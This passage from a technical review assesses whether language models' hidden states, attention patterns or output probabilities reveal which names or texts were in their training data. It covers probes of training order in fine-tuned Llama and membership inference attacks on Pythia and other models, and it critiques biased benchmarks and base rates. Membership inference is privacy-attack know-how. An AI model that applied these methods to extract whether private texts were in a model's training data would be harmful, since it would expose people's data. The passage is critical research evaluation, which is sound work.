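| Pair's count | GPT-J → OLMo | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Transfer from OLMo to GPT-J worked well, with little loss compared with testing on OLMo itself. From GPT-J to OLMo, the maps improved the answer-count score by only 0.08, which is less than the reported uncertainty in any of the three scores (0.09 to 0.17). Merullo and colleagues describe the error on a new model as low, but that fits only the transfer from OLMo to GPT-J. For pairs in OLMo, always predicting the average was about as good as using the maps, because most of the true counts are close to the average.

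Individual estimates can have much larger errors than the average. These estimates come from a forest trained on OLMo and tested on GPT-J, and the true counts are from the Pile.

| Subject | Answer | Estimated count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menangle Park (a place) | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 |
| Will Smith (his mother) | Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 |
| Prince William (his mother) | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
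| Prince Harry (his mother) | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |
| Arcturus (a star) | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |

The forest's estimates for Australia and Caroline Bright are good, and they show that it can produce both very large and very small numbers. But it gave two estimates for "Princess Diana" that differ by a factor of 44, depending on which of her sons was the subject. Someone studying a secret training text would have no true count, so they couldn't tell which estimate was closer. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the method without other evidence.

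### What OLMo says about a name's popularity

Counts from a public corpus can also test a model's verbal claims. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's training data. They then asked two chat models trained on that text to rate the popularity of each from 0 to 1,000, or to say which of two was more popular.

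| Names | 7B: rating | 7B: comparing pairs | 32B: rating | 32B: comparing pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rarest half | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Most common half | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The numbers are rank correlations with the counts, averaged over the five kinds of name. The high values in the top row partly reflect how the researchers chose the names. From 5,000 of each kind, they kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most common, which raises the correlation for any measure of popularity. Within each half, the correlations are much lower. The models can distinguish a famous name from an obscure one, but their statements don't reliably indicate which of two obscure names appeared more often in the training data.

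Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow popularity on Wikipedia. They don't test this, because they compare each measure only with the training counts and never the models' judgments with page views. Page views are a poor substitute for training counts among the rarest names, where it matters most. The correlation between the two was only 0.10 for those names, compared with 0.76 over all the names.

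The models had no way to say that they didn't recognize a name, and the study didn't examine their hidden states. Running a probe on the same names would show whether the hidden states rank rare names better than the models' statements do.

### From a common name to a particular document

"Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile. GPT-J came out in 2021, so it can't have trained on a newspaper article about her published in 2026. But a good familiarity probe would still respond strongly to her name in that article, so a strong response wouldn't show that the article was in the training data.

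Suppose the article is from 2015 and was in the Pile. Without it, the count would have been 27,084 instead of 27,094. That is a difference of about 0.0004 in natural logarithms, and the random forest's average error is 2.1, more than 5,000 times as large. A better method might reduce the error to a tenth of that, which would still be far too large to detect one article.

A high estimate does support the broader conclusion that the training text often mentioned Diana and probably contained a lot about the British royal family. Merullo and colleagues suggest using their method this way, for example to find out whether a developer trained a model on Java code. If a topic was common in the training text, any given article on it might also be somewhat more likely to have been included. But that raises the chance for every article about Diana from the same period, so it can't show which of them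 the model trained on.

The evidence is weakest for rare names, which could otherwise offer a way around this, since a model that recognizes a name found in only one document must have trained on that document. The good linear maps appeared at averages of a thousand or more co-occurrences, and the Pythia probe learned to treat names with one or two occurrences as unseen.

A model can also react to a rare name because it resembles a better-known one. Rohweder and colleagues found that "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" were among OLMo 3's strongest associations with the actor Barry Sobel. These words fit Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi. The signal for Barry apparently came from text about Henry, and searching the training text for "Barry Sobel" wouldn't reveal this.

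A membership test therefore has to hold the name constant. It could compare two articles about Diana from the same newspaper and the same month, only one of which was in the training data. Her name is equally familiar in both, so a difference in the model's internal signal would have to come from the rest of the text. Membership tests on whole documents try to measure that difference.

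## Llama fine-tuned in a known order: activations that separate seen from unseen names

In most of the experiments so far, the names a model had seen in training also differed from unseen names in fame or spelling, and a probe could have relied on either. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, removed both cues by inventing the names and controlling when each one appeared in training. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model from Meta with 16 layers, and *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued its training on a much smaller data set. The version published at ICLR in 2026 has the same main results.

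### Names that carry no clue

The data set contains facts about 16,000 famous people. The researchers replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string of letters such as "sjdhf", and used the same alias in every question about that person. In one example, the question is when sjdhf was born and the answer is "1st century BC".

The model trained on six groups of about 2,600 people each, one group at a time. It went through each group's questions, four per person, five times before moving on to the next group. It therefore saw each alias in 20 training examples, all in one known stage.

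Fine-tuning on aliases in a known order gives much cleaner labels than comparing real and invented names, because the researchers know when and how often the model trained on each alias. In the Pythia study, some names labelled as unseen had occurred in the training text. The aliases are also random strings, so none of them is famous and their spelling doesn't reveal which group they belong to.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this by training a probe on activations for the same aliases from Llama before any fine-tuning. The probe was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. The Polish and Pythia studies couldn't include this check because they had no copy of the model that hadn't been trained on text containing the real names.

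A second version of the data uses phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" as aliases and words the facts in many more ways. For both versions, the researchers gave the model a question it had not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", without the answer, and recorded the hidden states at every layer and token.

### Six groups in a line

The researchers averaged each group's layer 13 hidden states at the last token of the question. They then took the difference between the averages for the first and last groups as a direction. The six averages lay in training order along this direction, roughly on a straight line. This happened in four separate fine-tuning runs with different aliases.

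The direction comes from the first and last groups, so it tends to put those two far apart. But this doesn't determine the order of the four groups between them, and two of the four runs weren't used to build the direction. If the order in such a run were random, all six groups would be in the correct order once in 720 times. Directions built from most other pairs of groups gave the same order. The exceptions were directions built from neighboring groups early in training, which put a few averages in the wrong place.

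Although the six averages fall in a neat line, the groups overlap heavily in the plane that best spreads those averages out, which accounts for only 1.13 percent of the variation in the hidden states. A linear probe separates the groups better because it isn't limited to that plane. The researchers trained probes on 80 percent of the aliases in two groups and tested them on the other 20 percent. The table shows how often such probes assigned a new alias to the right group.

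| Model and training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, random strings, first against last group | over 90% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, phrases, first against last group | about 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA adapters only, first against last group | about 85% |
| Control: all groups mixed together from the start | 50% |
| Control: no fine-tuning | 50% |
| Control: shuffled labels | 50% |

Groups from neighboring stages were harder to separate, especially for early stages. The signal also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The probes worked equally well when fine-tuning used 20 different sentences about each person once, instead of four sentences five times, so the signal doesn't require repeated sentences.

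The lines from the four runs were also roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction existed in Llama before fine-tuning, since separate runs would otherwise have created different directions. That is plausible, but all four runs started from the same weights and used the same kind of fact, so fine-tuning could have created similar directions each time.

### From never seen to seen most recently

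The accuracy of over 90 percent is for distinguishing two groups that the model had already seen. The comparison between seen and unseen names matters more for judging whether a name was in the training data. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the model after each stage and located all six groups along the direction in each copy, including groups it hadn't been trained on yet. The unseen groups lay at one end and the most recent group at the other, with older groups in between.

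In the copies saved after the fourth stage or later, however, the first group lay in the same place as the unseen groups. A membership test that used only this direction would classify the first group's names as unseen. The researchers found a better direction by subtracting the average for the first group from the average for groups not yet seen. It clearly separated the unseen groups from the seen ones and also put the seen groups in order. They don't report how accurately it classifies individual names, so we can't tell how well it would work as a membership test.

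Because one direction captures both distinctions, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the difference between known and unknown names in Gemma 2 may be part of a more detailed record of when a model learned something. They add that both could reflect some form of confidence, but they didn't test the Gemma latents.

#### What moves a group along the direction

Position could depend on when the model first saw a group or on when it last saw it. To find out, the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, as a seventh stage. That group moved to the "most recent" end, so position can't depend only on first exposure. Groups that originally came after it sometimes moved too, and their order reversed.

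Training one stage for 15 epochs (passes through the data) instead of five moved its group further toward the "recent" end. A high score could therefore mean that the model was trained on a name recently or many times.

The researchers then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. All groups were now equally recent, but their average activations kept the original order. A new probe distinguished the first group from the last with about 63 percent accuracy for random strings, down from over 90, and about 60 percent for phrases, down from about 80. These are the best results over several layers and tokens, but selection can't explain the 63 percent, because a probe guessing on roughly 1,000 test aliases would usually score within three points of 50.

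This is hard to explain if the direction records the latest exposure. The average time of all exposures doesn't fit well either, because the gap between the first and last groups would then halve after five mixed epochs and shrink to a seventh after 30. The measured accuracy fell in the first few epochs and then stayed mostly flat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training doesn't erase the distinction because it doesn't harm the model's predictions. In slides for a talk on the paper, Krasheninnikov (2026) still calls recency "a good interpretation" of the direction.

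### Size, confidence and loss

A probe might separate the groups because the model is more confident about recent names, or because their hidden states have larger norms. In a model fine-tuned in two stages, the norms at the last token were 4.5 percent larger on average for the second group. If the norms are normally distributed, they alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67. But at an earlier token, where the average norms were identical, a probe still reached about 70 percent accuracy.

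For a broader test, the researchers calculated six statistics of each hidden state, including its length and largest value, and seven statistics of the model's scores for the next word, including how evenly they were spread. They divided the range of each statistic into bins and kept equal numbers of early and late names in each combination of bins, so the statistics would give a probe trained on these names little help in telling early from late. Because balancing discards many names, they compared this probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

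Balancing the six hidden-state statistics lowered the probe's accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three of the last ten tokens. Balancing the seven output statistics had a larger effect, but at only two tokens. The researchers also generated 20 continuations from each token with the model and balanced measures of how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This lowered accuracy by several points at most of the tokens, so the model's confidence probably explains a small part of the signal.

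A closely related explanation is that the probe picks up the model's loss, or prediction error. If the model predicts recently learned text better, such a probe could appear to detect training order. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an informal write-up, found that in the same Llama model, a linear map from the hidden state at a token could estimate the score the model had given that token before reading it. In most layers in the second half of the model, the map explained over 60 percent of the variation in the score.

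Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced a similar quantity, the probabilities the model had given to earlier tokens in the question, and found that this had almost no effect at most positions. Loss on the question is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the test questions contain no answers, so the balancing doesn't control for how well the model remembers the facts about each person. The model may have forgotten more about the first group than the last. Comparing early and late names whose facts the model recalls equally well would show whether forgetting explains the signal.

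### Which stage contained a particular question

Most of these results concern names, but one experiment comes closer to testing whether a model retains a trace of a particular text. The researchers included every name in two stages but asked different questions about it in each. For example, the model might see a question about one person's birth date in the first stage and about another person's in the second. The researchers then used a probe to predict from the hidden state which stage had contained the exact question.

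This comparison keeps the name the same, as would comparing two articles about Princess Diana, so the probe can only use the question's training history.

The probes were right about 60 percent of the time. An early workshop version of the paper, *Language models' activations linearly encode training-order recency*, gives an accuracy of about 90 percent for names in a model fine-tuned in two stages. Mixed training completely removed the signal for questions, but the signal for names remained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model probably encodes the two differently.

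The model had trained on every question in the test, so the result doesn't measure membership, though it is discouraging for membership judgments. The mixed training showed the model each question many more times and removed only the trace of the order. The model might still have distinguished these questions from ones it had never seen.

It is also unclear whether an article would be easier or harder to detect than one of these questions. Only the name is distinctive in a short question built from a template, while an article has many distinctive phrases. But Llama had seen each question five times in quick succession, and a model may see an article only once during training.

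The same data could support a direct test of whether the hidden states carry a trace of a particular text, beyond familiarity with its subject. The researchers had six questions about each person and trained the model on only four. If the two omitted questions varied from person to person, a probe could be trained to separate trained from untrained questions about the same name. Accuracy well above 50 percent would be evidence of such a trace.

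### Training the model to name the stage

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model could report the signal. They took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further on 80 percent of the aliases, about 12,800, to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On the remaining aliases, it answered correctly 79.8 percent of the time.

The wording of the question can't explain this result. The aliases are random, and probes on Llama before fine-tuning did no better than chance, so a second model given the question but not the training data would perform at chance too. Many of the introspection tests described earlier can't rule out this explanation, because their input already contains the answer. Ruling it out also makes the result more convincing than that of MIA-Tuner, whose trained yes-or-no answers may have depended on the dates of Wikipedia articles.

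But this training may have done little more than build a probe into the model. From thousands of labelled examples, the later layers could learn to output "A" for one pattern in the hidden state and "B" for another, even if the model had never used the pattern before. The researchers don't claim that the model uses the signal in ordinary operation, and they leave open whether a model can ever report it without such training. The experiment therefore shows that the model can report the information after extra training, but gives no sign that it does so unprompted. This fits the earlier results for models without the extra training.

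The model was also trained to give only two answers, both of which meant that it had seen the name. Training it to answer "never" as well would make a better test of stated recognition. Even then, asking the model would have little practical advantage over using a probe, because anyone who can fine-tune a model this way can normally read its hidden states too, and the probe was about 10 points more accurate with the same kind of labels.

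### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Most of a model's knowledge comes from *pretraining*, the first phase of training, in which it learns from a very large body of text. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with at most 8 billion parameters and data they describe as fairly artificial.

With 128 examples in each training step, all six stages took about 2,500 steps, compared with 143,000 for Pythia's pretraining. When the researchers tested the model, it had trained on even the oldest names only about 2,000 steps earlier. Fine-tuning may also leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough to reveal the subject. This bias can't separate Llama's six groups, because they share a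 subject, but it is a reason to expect weaker signals if the same text were spread through pretraining.

Researchers who use probes for other purposes already treat training order as a possible source of error. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing false facts and used a probe to test whether the models represented those facts as true. A probe could seem to detect falsehood when it was detecting that the model had learned something recently or from artificial text. To control for this, it also implanted true facts in the same way. Without those true facts in its training data, the probe identified some of the false facts more easily.

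#### Why order affects the weights at all

Two models can train on exactly the same data and end up with different weights because the order differed. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, analyzes the simplest case, one training step on source A and one on source B. Each step moves the weights against the *gradient* g, which gives the slope of the loss, by an amount that depends on the step size η. The first step changes the slope that the second one encounters, and the *Hessian* H measures how quickly the slope changes. For small steps, the difference between the two orders is approximately

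(weights after A, then B) − (weights after B, then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and η is 0.1. At 0, source A has a slope of −1 and a Hessian of 1, and source B has a slope of −6 and a Hessian of 3. Training on A moves the weight to 0.1, where B's slope is −5.7, so training on B then moves it to 0.67. In the reverse order, B moves the weight to 0.6, where A's slope is −0.4, so A then moves it to 0.64. The two final weights differ by 0.03, which matches the formula, 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × (−6)) = 0.03.

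Sweeney used this expression to tell which of two models had been trained in which order, and was right in 92 percent of cases across four language models. The trace faded with further training. The method also requires both models and both data sources, so it can't show when a single model learned a particular name or text.

#### Traces of pretraining order

Early evidence suggested that the order of pretraining data hardly matters. *Pythia* (2023) looked for passages that its models had memorized, meaning that a model given the start of a passage could continue it exactly. The memorized passages were spread through training about as evenly as chance would predict.

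Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used a more sensitive measure and did find that models gave slightly higher probability to passages from later in training. They calculated the probability that Pythia and OLMo models gave to as many as a million short passages from their training data, and correlated it with each passage's position in training. To control for how predictable the passages were, they also compared each model with one trained independently, ideally on nearly the same data in another order.

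Kuditipudi and colleagues found that OLMo 7B still showed a trace of the order of its first pass through the data after training on 544 billion more tokens, although they needed 64 million tokens of text to detect it. This resembles the signal that survived mixed training in Llama, but the OLMo study measured output probabilities, not hidden states. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose looking for pretraining order along the direction they found in fine-tuning, which would test their result more directly.

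The trace in the probabilities is almost useless for dating a single text. The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, and even at 0.1, a passage from the second half of training would score higher than one from the first half only about 55 percent of the time. Over hundreds of thousands of passages, such a small difference is enough to show that one model derives from another.

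## Whole texts: probes trained to separate training texts from others

Researchers call a test of whether a model trained on a particular text a *membership inference attack*, because it can expose private data. The usual test starts from the model's loss. If the model gave probability p(tₖ) to each actual token tₖ in a text of n tokens, then

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ)

*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the tester picks a threshold and labels a text a member if the model predicts it well enough. But a model can also predict a text well because it is simple or formulaic. Some tests therefore compare the model's loss with that of a second model (a *reference model*) or with how far a standard program can compress the text. Another test, *Min-K% Prob*, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely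 tokens.

One can also train a probe on the model's hidden states for texts known to be in or out of its training data, then apply it to other texts. The probe might pick up traces that don't show in the model's predictions. In the best-controlled comparison so far, these probes mostly reach AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.60. Published scores go up to 0.99, but the highest come from test sets where the training texts differ from the others in date or style.

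### Two ways to get labelled texts

In June 2024, Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, created their own examples of training texts by fine-tuning. They collected texts that the model couldn't have trained on, because the texts were newer than the model or because ChatGPT had just written them. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a random half of these texts for two passes. They then gave the copy every text, followed by "Is the above statement correct? Answer:", and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token to tell the two halves apart. They chose the layer using separate validation texts and applied the probe to the original model.

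The two test sets are WikiMIA and ArxivMIA. WikiMIA contains short Wikipedia passages about events, with passages about old events as members and passages about recent events as non-members. ArxivMIA contains abstracts in computer science and mathematics. Its members come from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, and its non-members date from 2024. Each AUROC in the table is from whichever version of the probe did better, the one trained on real texts or the one trained on texts written by ChatGPT.

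| Test set | Model | Best output-based test | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiMIA | Pythia 2.8B | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| WikiMIA | OPT 6.7B | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ArxivMIA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ArxivMIA | OpenLLaMA 13B | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The probe did better on computer science (0.64 to 0.67) than on mathematics (about 0.57). Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematical text is harder for models to memorize.

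Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024), in *LUMIA*, did not use fine-tuning. They ran texts already labelled as members or non-members through Pythia and GPT-Neo (both trained on the Pile) and averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens. They trained one probe per layer on 80 percent of the texts, tested it on the other 20 percent, and reported the result from the best layer. They call the probes linear but built them as small neural networks. On WikiMIA, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.99.

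Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues object that fine-tuning biases the earlier results, because the model is trained twice on any text that was already in the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues chose new texts to avoid this problem. A more serious objection is that the fine-tuned copy may not behave like the original, so a probe trained on the copy may not work on the model of interest. The fine-tuning experiments on Llama suggest the same problem, since the direction that marked recently trained names placed the oldest group among the unseen ones. Liu and colleagues' probe may likewise have learned to detect text from the last few training steps, whereas a model may have been trained on a pretraining text hundreds of thousands of steps earlier.

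A large advantage of their design is that they split the training texts at random, so the two halves had the same dates and style and the probe could not use either to tell them apart. The LUMIA probes were trained on the benchmark's own labels and could learn any difference between the groups. This probably explains most of the gap between 0.70 and 0.99 on WikiMIA.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

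Outsiders usually build a test set by treating texts from before a model's training cutoff as likely members and texts from after it as non-members. Duan and colleagues (2024) first pointed out that a high score on such a set might reflect the difference in dates, and found that scores rose as the time gap between the two groups grew. Das and colleagues (2024) then tested "blind" baselines, which separate the groups using only the texts. The LUMIA paper lists these baselines next to its own results and those of earlier membership tests.

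| Test set | Best earlier membership test | Blind baseline | LUMIA probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ArXiv-1 month | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Temporal ArXiv | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| WikiMIA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The blind baseline matched or beat the earlier membership tests on all five sets, although it had no access to the model. LUMIA's probes beat the blind baseline on four of the five, sometimes by a lot. But a language model's hidden states represent the date, topic and style of a text far better than a few simple rules do, so the extra accuracy may not come from memory of the training data.

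In the same week, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, published a similar check. They counted how often common words appeared in each text and trained a standard classifier on the counts. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on a set of copyrighted books and 0.60 on ArxivMIA. The most useful features on WikiMIA were years such as 2014 and 2023. For the books, one cue was the use of "didn't" or "did not", because formatting differed between the two groups.

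Such differences are hard to remove. In earlier work, Meeus and his co-authors matched the original publication years of members and non-members from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. The word-count classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard notices at the start and end of each book. Cutting the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUROC only to 0.89. The books that Gutenberg added later contained fewer old spellings and fewer racial slurs.

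LUMIA's layer-by-layer results also suggest that its probes rely on wording in the sets divided by date. On those sets, the probes on Pythia already worked well in layers 3 to 5, where hidden states are still close to the individual words. On the Pile-based sets, which aren't divided by date, they worked best in deeper layers.

A control could measure the effect of dates directly. The Pile dates from 2020, so a researcher could label articles from 2021 as members and articles from 2025 as non-members, even though Pythia trained on neither. Any score above 0.5 would come from differences between the texts. LUMIA's test on ArxivMIA may have partly done this by accident. The members in that test come from RedPajama, which dates from 2023, so some are probably too recent for Pythia or GPT-Neo to have trained on. The probe still reached 0.84 on the computer science abstracts.

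### Scores when chance decides membership

The Pile comes with a small, randomly chosen held-out portion that Pythia and GPT-Neo didn't train on. Comparing training texts with held-out texts removes the difference in dates. On the unfiltered split, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.55 in all seven parts of the Pile they checked.

The problem with a random split is instead that many held-out texts share passages with training texts. Duan and colleagues therefore created MIMIR, a set of Pile texts without the held-out texts that overlapped most with the training data. A light filter removes texts that share more than 80 percent of their 13-word sequences with the training data, and a heavy filter removes those that share more than 20 percent of their 7-word sequences.

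On the lightly filtered version, output-based tests hardly work. Meeus and colleagues ran eleven of them on Pythia 6.9B, excluding GitHub code, and every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.54. The next table compares their word-count classifier with LUMIA's probe on Pythia 12B.

| Part of the Pile | Word counts, light filter | Probe, light filter | Word counts, heavy filter | Probe, heavy filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
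| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Web pages | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Medical papers | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Research preprints | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hacker News posts | 0.50 | 0.58 | not reported | 0.69 |
| GitHub code | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

All the probe columns use the same model, yet the probe's score on medical papers rises from 0.58 to 0.98 when the heavy filter replaces the light one. Part of this rise may be real, since the remaining non-members share less text with the training data. But the heavy filter leaves mostly unusual texts, which word counts alone can often identify. The probe and the word-count classifier both gain most on medical papers and mathematics problems. On GitHub, even the light filter leaves a clear difference between the groups, and Meeus and colleagues advise against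 using that part.

The only results that hold up are therefore the probe's six light-filter scores outside GitHub, which range from 0.57 to 0.60. A reference-model test scored 0.51 to 0.58 on the same parts and slightly beat the probe on Wikipedia. The biggest difference was on mathematics problems, where the probe scored 0.60 and the reference-model test scored 0.51.

Even these probe scores are probably a little too high. Each test used about 200 members and 200 non-members, and at that size a useless probe would typically score about 0.03 above or below 0.5. Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces this error, but they also reported the best of dozens of layers. As in Brzezinka's search over layers, picking the best layer can by itself raise a useless probe's score, here to perhaps 0.53 to 0.55.

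Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues respond to the criticism of biased test sets by reporting results on both sets divided by date and sets with overlapping text. They argue that their probes beat earlier methods whether or not a set is biased. The lightly filtered results support a small advantage over output-based tests. The paper's more striking scores come from the biased sets, so the lightly filtered results don't support treating those scores as evidence of memory.

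Researchers have run two tests of Liu and colleagues' probe in which they controlled what the model trained on. Liu and colleagues ran one of them, on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had added two question sets to its training data. The probe scored 0.54 on the set that appeared once and 0.52 on the set that appeared twice. It did slightly better than the output-based tests, but Liu and colleagues call the results unsatisfactory.

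Meeus and colleagues ran the other test on CroissantLLM, a French-English model. Researchers had planted artificial passages in its training data a known number of times, and the same process could generate matching passages that the model had never seen. The table gives AUROCs for passages of 100 tokens.

| Test | Planted 10 times | Planted 100 times | Planted 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
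| Loss | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Liu and colleagues' probe | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

After 1,000 repetitions, the model's predictions clearly reflected the passages, but the probe did not detect this. The passages were unusual because the researchers had deliberately made them hard to predict, and Liu and colleagues warn that their probe needs training texts from the same field as the test texts. When they trained it on WikiMIA and tested it on ArxivMIA, its score fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The CroissantLLM result is therefore stronger evidence against this probe than against internal signals in general.

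### Attention patterns and other internal signals

Later studies have looked beyond single hidden states. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, used attention scores. One measure is the center of a token's attention, the weighted average of the positions it attends to. If a token's weights on positions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the center is 2.3. If the weights in the next layer are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the center moves to 2.7, a drift of 0.4. They also compared whole attention patterns between neighboring layers, and measured how the patterns changed when they dropped words, replaced words or put an unrelated text in front. A small neural network combined the measures.

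On WikiMIA passages of 32 tokens, this classifier reached AUROCs of 0.98 to nearly 1.00 in five models. On passages of 128 tokens, it scored between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the model and the measures. Word counts alone reached 0.99 at both lengths, so these results can't show that attention reveals membership.

Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia on MIMIR, where their best scores on the 6.9B model ranged from 0.71 on web pages to 1.00 on GitHub and mathematics problems. They appear to have used a heavily filtered version, because a simple output-based test scored 0.86 on their mathematics problems. In LUMIA's comparison, the loss test scored 0.92 on the heavily filtered problems and only 0.49 on the lightly filtered ones. The attention classifier beat word counts on the heavily filtered texts, but, as with LUMIA, that could be because attention captures more about the same unusual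 texts than word counts do.

Their explanation of the signal is also inconsistent. They first predict that members will react more strongly when words are dropped, since the change turns a memorized text into a new one, and show a graph in which this happens. Later they write that members stay more stable than non-members. The classifier can learn either pattern, so its scores don't depend on which is right, but neither outcome is much evidence of memorization if both count as signs of it.

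*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) presents internal signals as a complement to the finding that output-based tests barely beat guessing. Its 2026 version reports an average AUROC of 0.85 from hidden states and attention on popular benchmarks, and concludes that a model's internal behavior can reveal exposure even when its outputs seem safe. That is possible, but the average is hard to interpret because word counts can nearly solve some of the popular benchmarks. A score on lightly filtered Pile texts, beside a text-only baseline, would be more informative.

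Two papers from 2026 use other signals to try to identify training texts. *G-Drift MIA* measures how a model's internal features for a text change after a training step. *When Routing Reveals Membership* studies models that send different tokens to different parts of the model, and uses the record of which parts handle each token. Both methods need the same controls as a probe, because a text's style could affect these signals too.

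### Attacks with many reference models

Weak results might only mean that the tests are poor. In the strongest kind of membership test, researchers train many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles. This controls for some texts being easier to predict than others, because every model is compared on the same text. But training that many language models takes a great deal of compute.

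Hayes and colleagues (2025) applied strong attacks to pretrained language models in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. The attacks did better than chance, so membership leaves a detectable trace, but their AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Internal probes might score higher, because they use information that these attacks may not. Even so, the result makes a claimed AUROC of 0.99 from a single model, with no reference models, hard to believe without strong controls.

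Hayes and colleagues also found that random choices in training, such as the order of the data, changed the verdict on many individual texts so often that it was statistically no different from a coin flip. A good average score can hide this, because a few easily detected texts can raise the average while the verdict on most others is close to random.

It is easier to detect whether a text was used for fine-tuning, because the original model is often available for comparison. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the two models on the tokens the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly. Fine-tuning on a text raises the probability of the correct token in those places, even if another token remains more likely. Both models usually predict easy tokens well, so those tokens help little. For pretraining data, a matching model from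 just before the text was added is rarely available.

### From a ranking to a claim about one text

Suppose a probe flags 60 percent of texts that were in the training data and 5 percent of texts that weren't. A newspaper uses it on 10,000 articles, of which 100, or 1 percent, were in the training data. The probe flags 60 of those 100 articles and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 60 of its 555 flags, or about 11 percent, are correct.

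The result depends heavily on how many of the articles were members to begin with.

| Share of candidates that are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |

A flag from this probe multiplies the odds of membership by 0.60/0.05, or 12. With a flag, the newspaper can have a strong case if it already has good reason to think that the developer copied its website, but if it has no other evidence, most flags will be wrong.

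This imaginary probe is also much better than the real ones. If the scores of members and non-members follow normal distributions of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.91. A probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would catch only about 10 percent of members at the same false-alarm rate. A flag from that probe would double the odds that a text is a member, so if 1 percent of texts were members, about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. Liu and colleagues measured similar rates on ArxivMIA, where their probe caught 7 to 9 percent of members at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

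Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more members. When 1 percent of candidates are members, a probe that catches 60 percent of them can wrongly flag only about one non-member in 1,500 if 90 percent of its flags are to be right. Verifying such a low rate takes many thousands of non-members, and the usual test sets are far too small. Zaree and colleagues report that their attention classifier caught 87.9 percent of members in Llama 2 13B at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But WikiMIA has only 389 non-members of the length they tested, or about 78 in each fold of their cross-validation. One false alarm among 78 is 1.3 percent, so the figure for a fold is the share of members caught at a cutoff with no false alarms. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 4 percent, a fold would have no false alarms about one time in 25.

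The tester also has to set the cutoff on non-members that resemble the text in question, because a rate measured on Wikipedia passages may be quite different for newspaper articles. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Pre-training Text in Black-box LLMs*, suggest that writers' unpublished manuscripts can serve as non-members. A newspaper could use articles it wrote in the same period but never published, if they don't differ in other ways, such as by being less polished.

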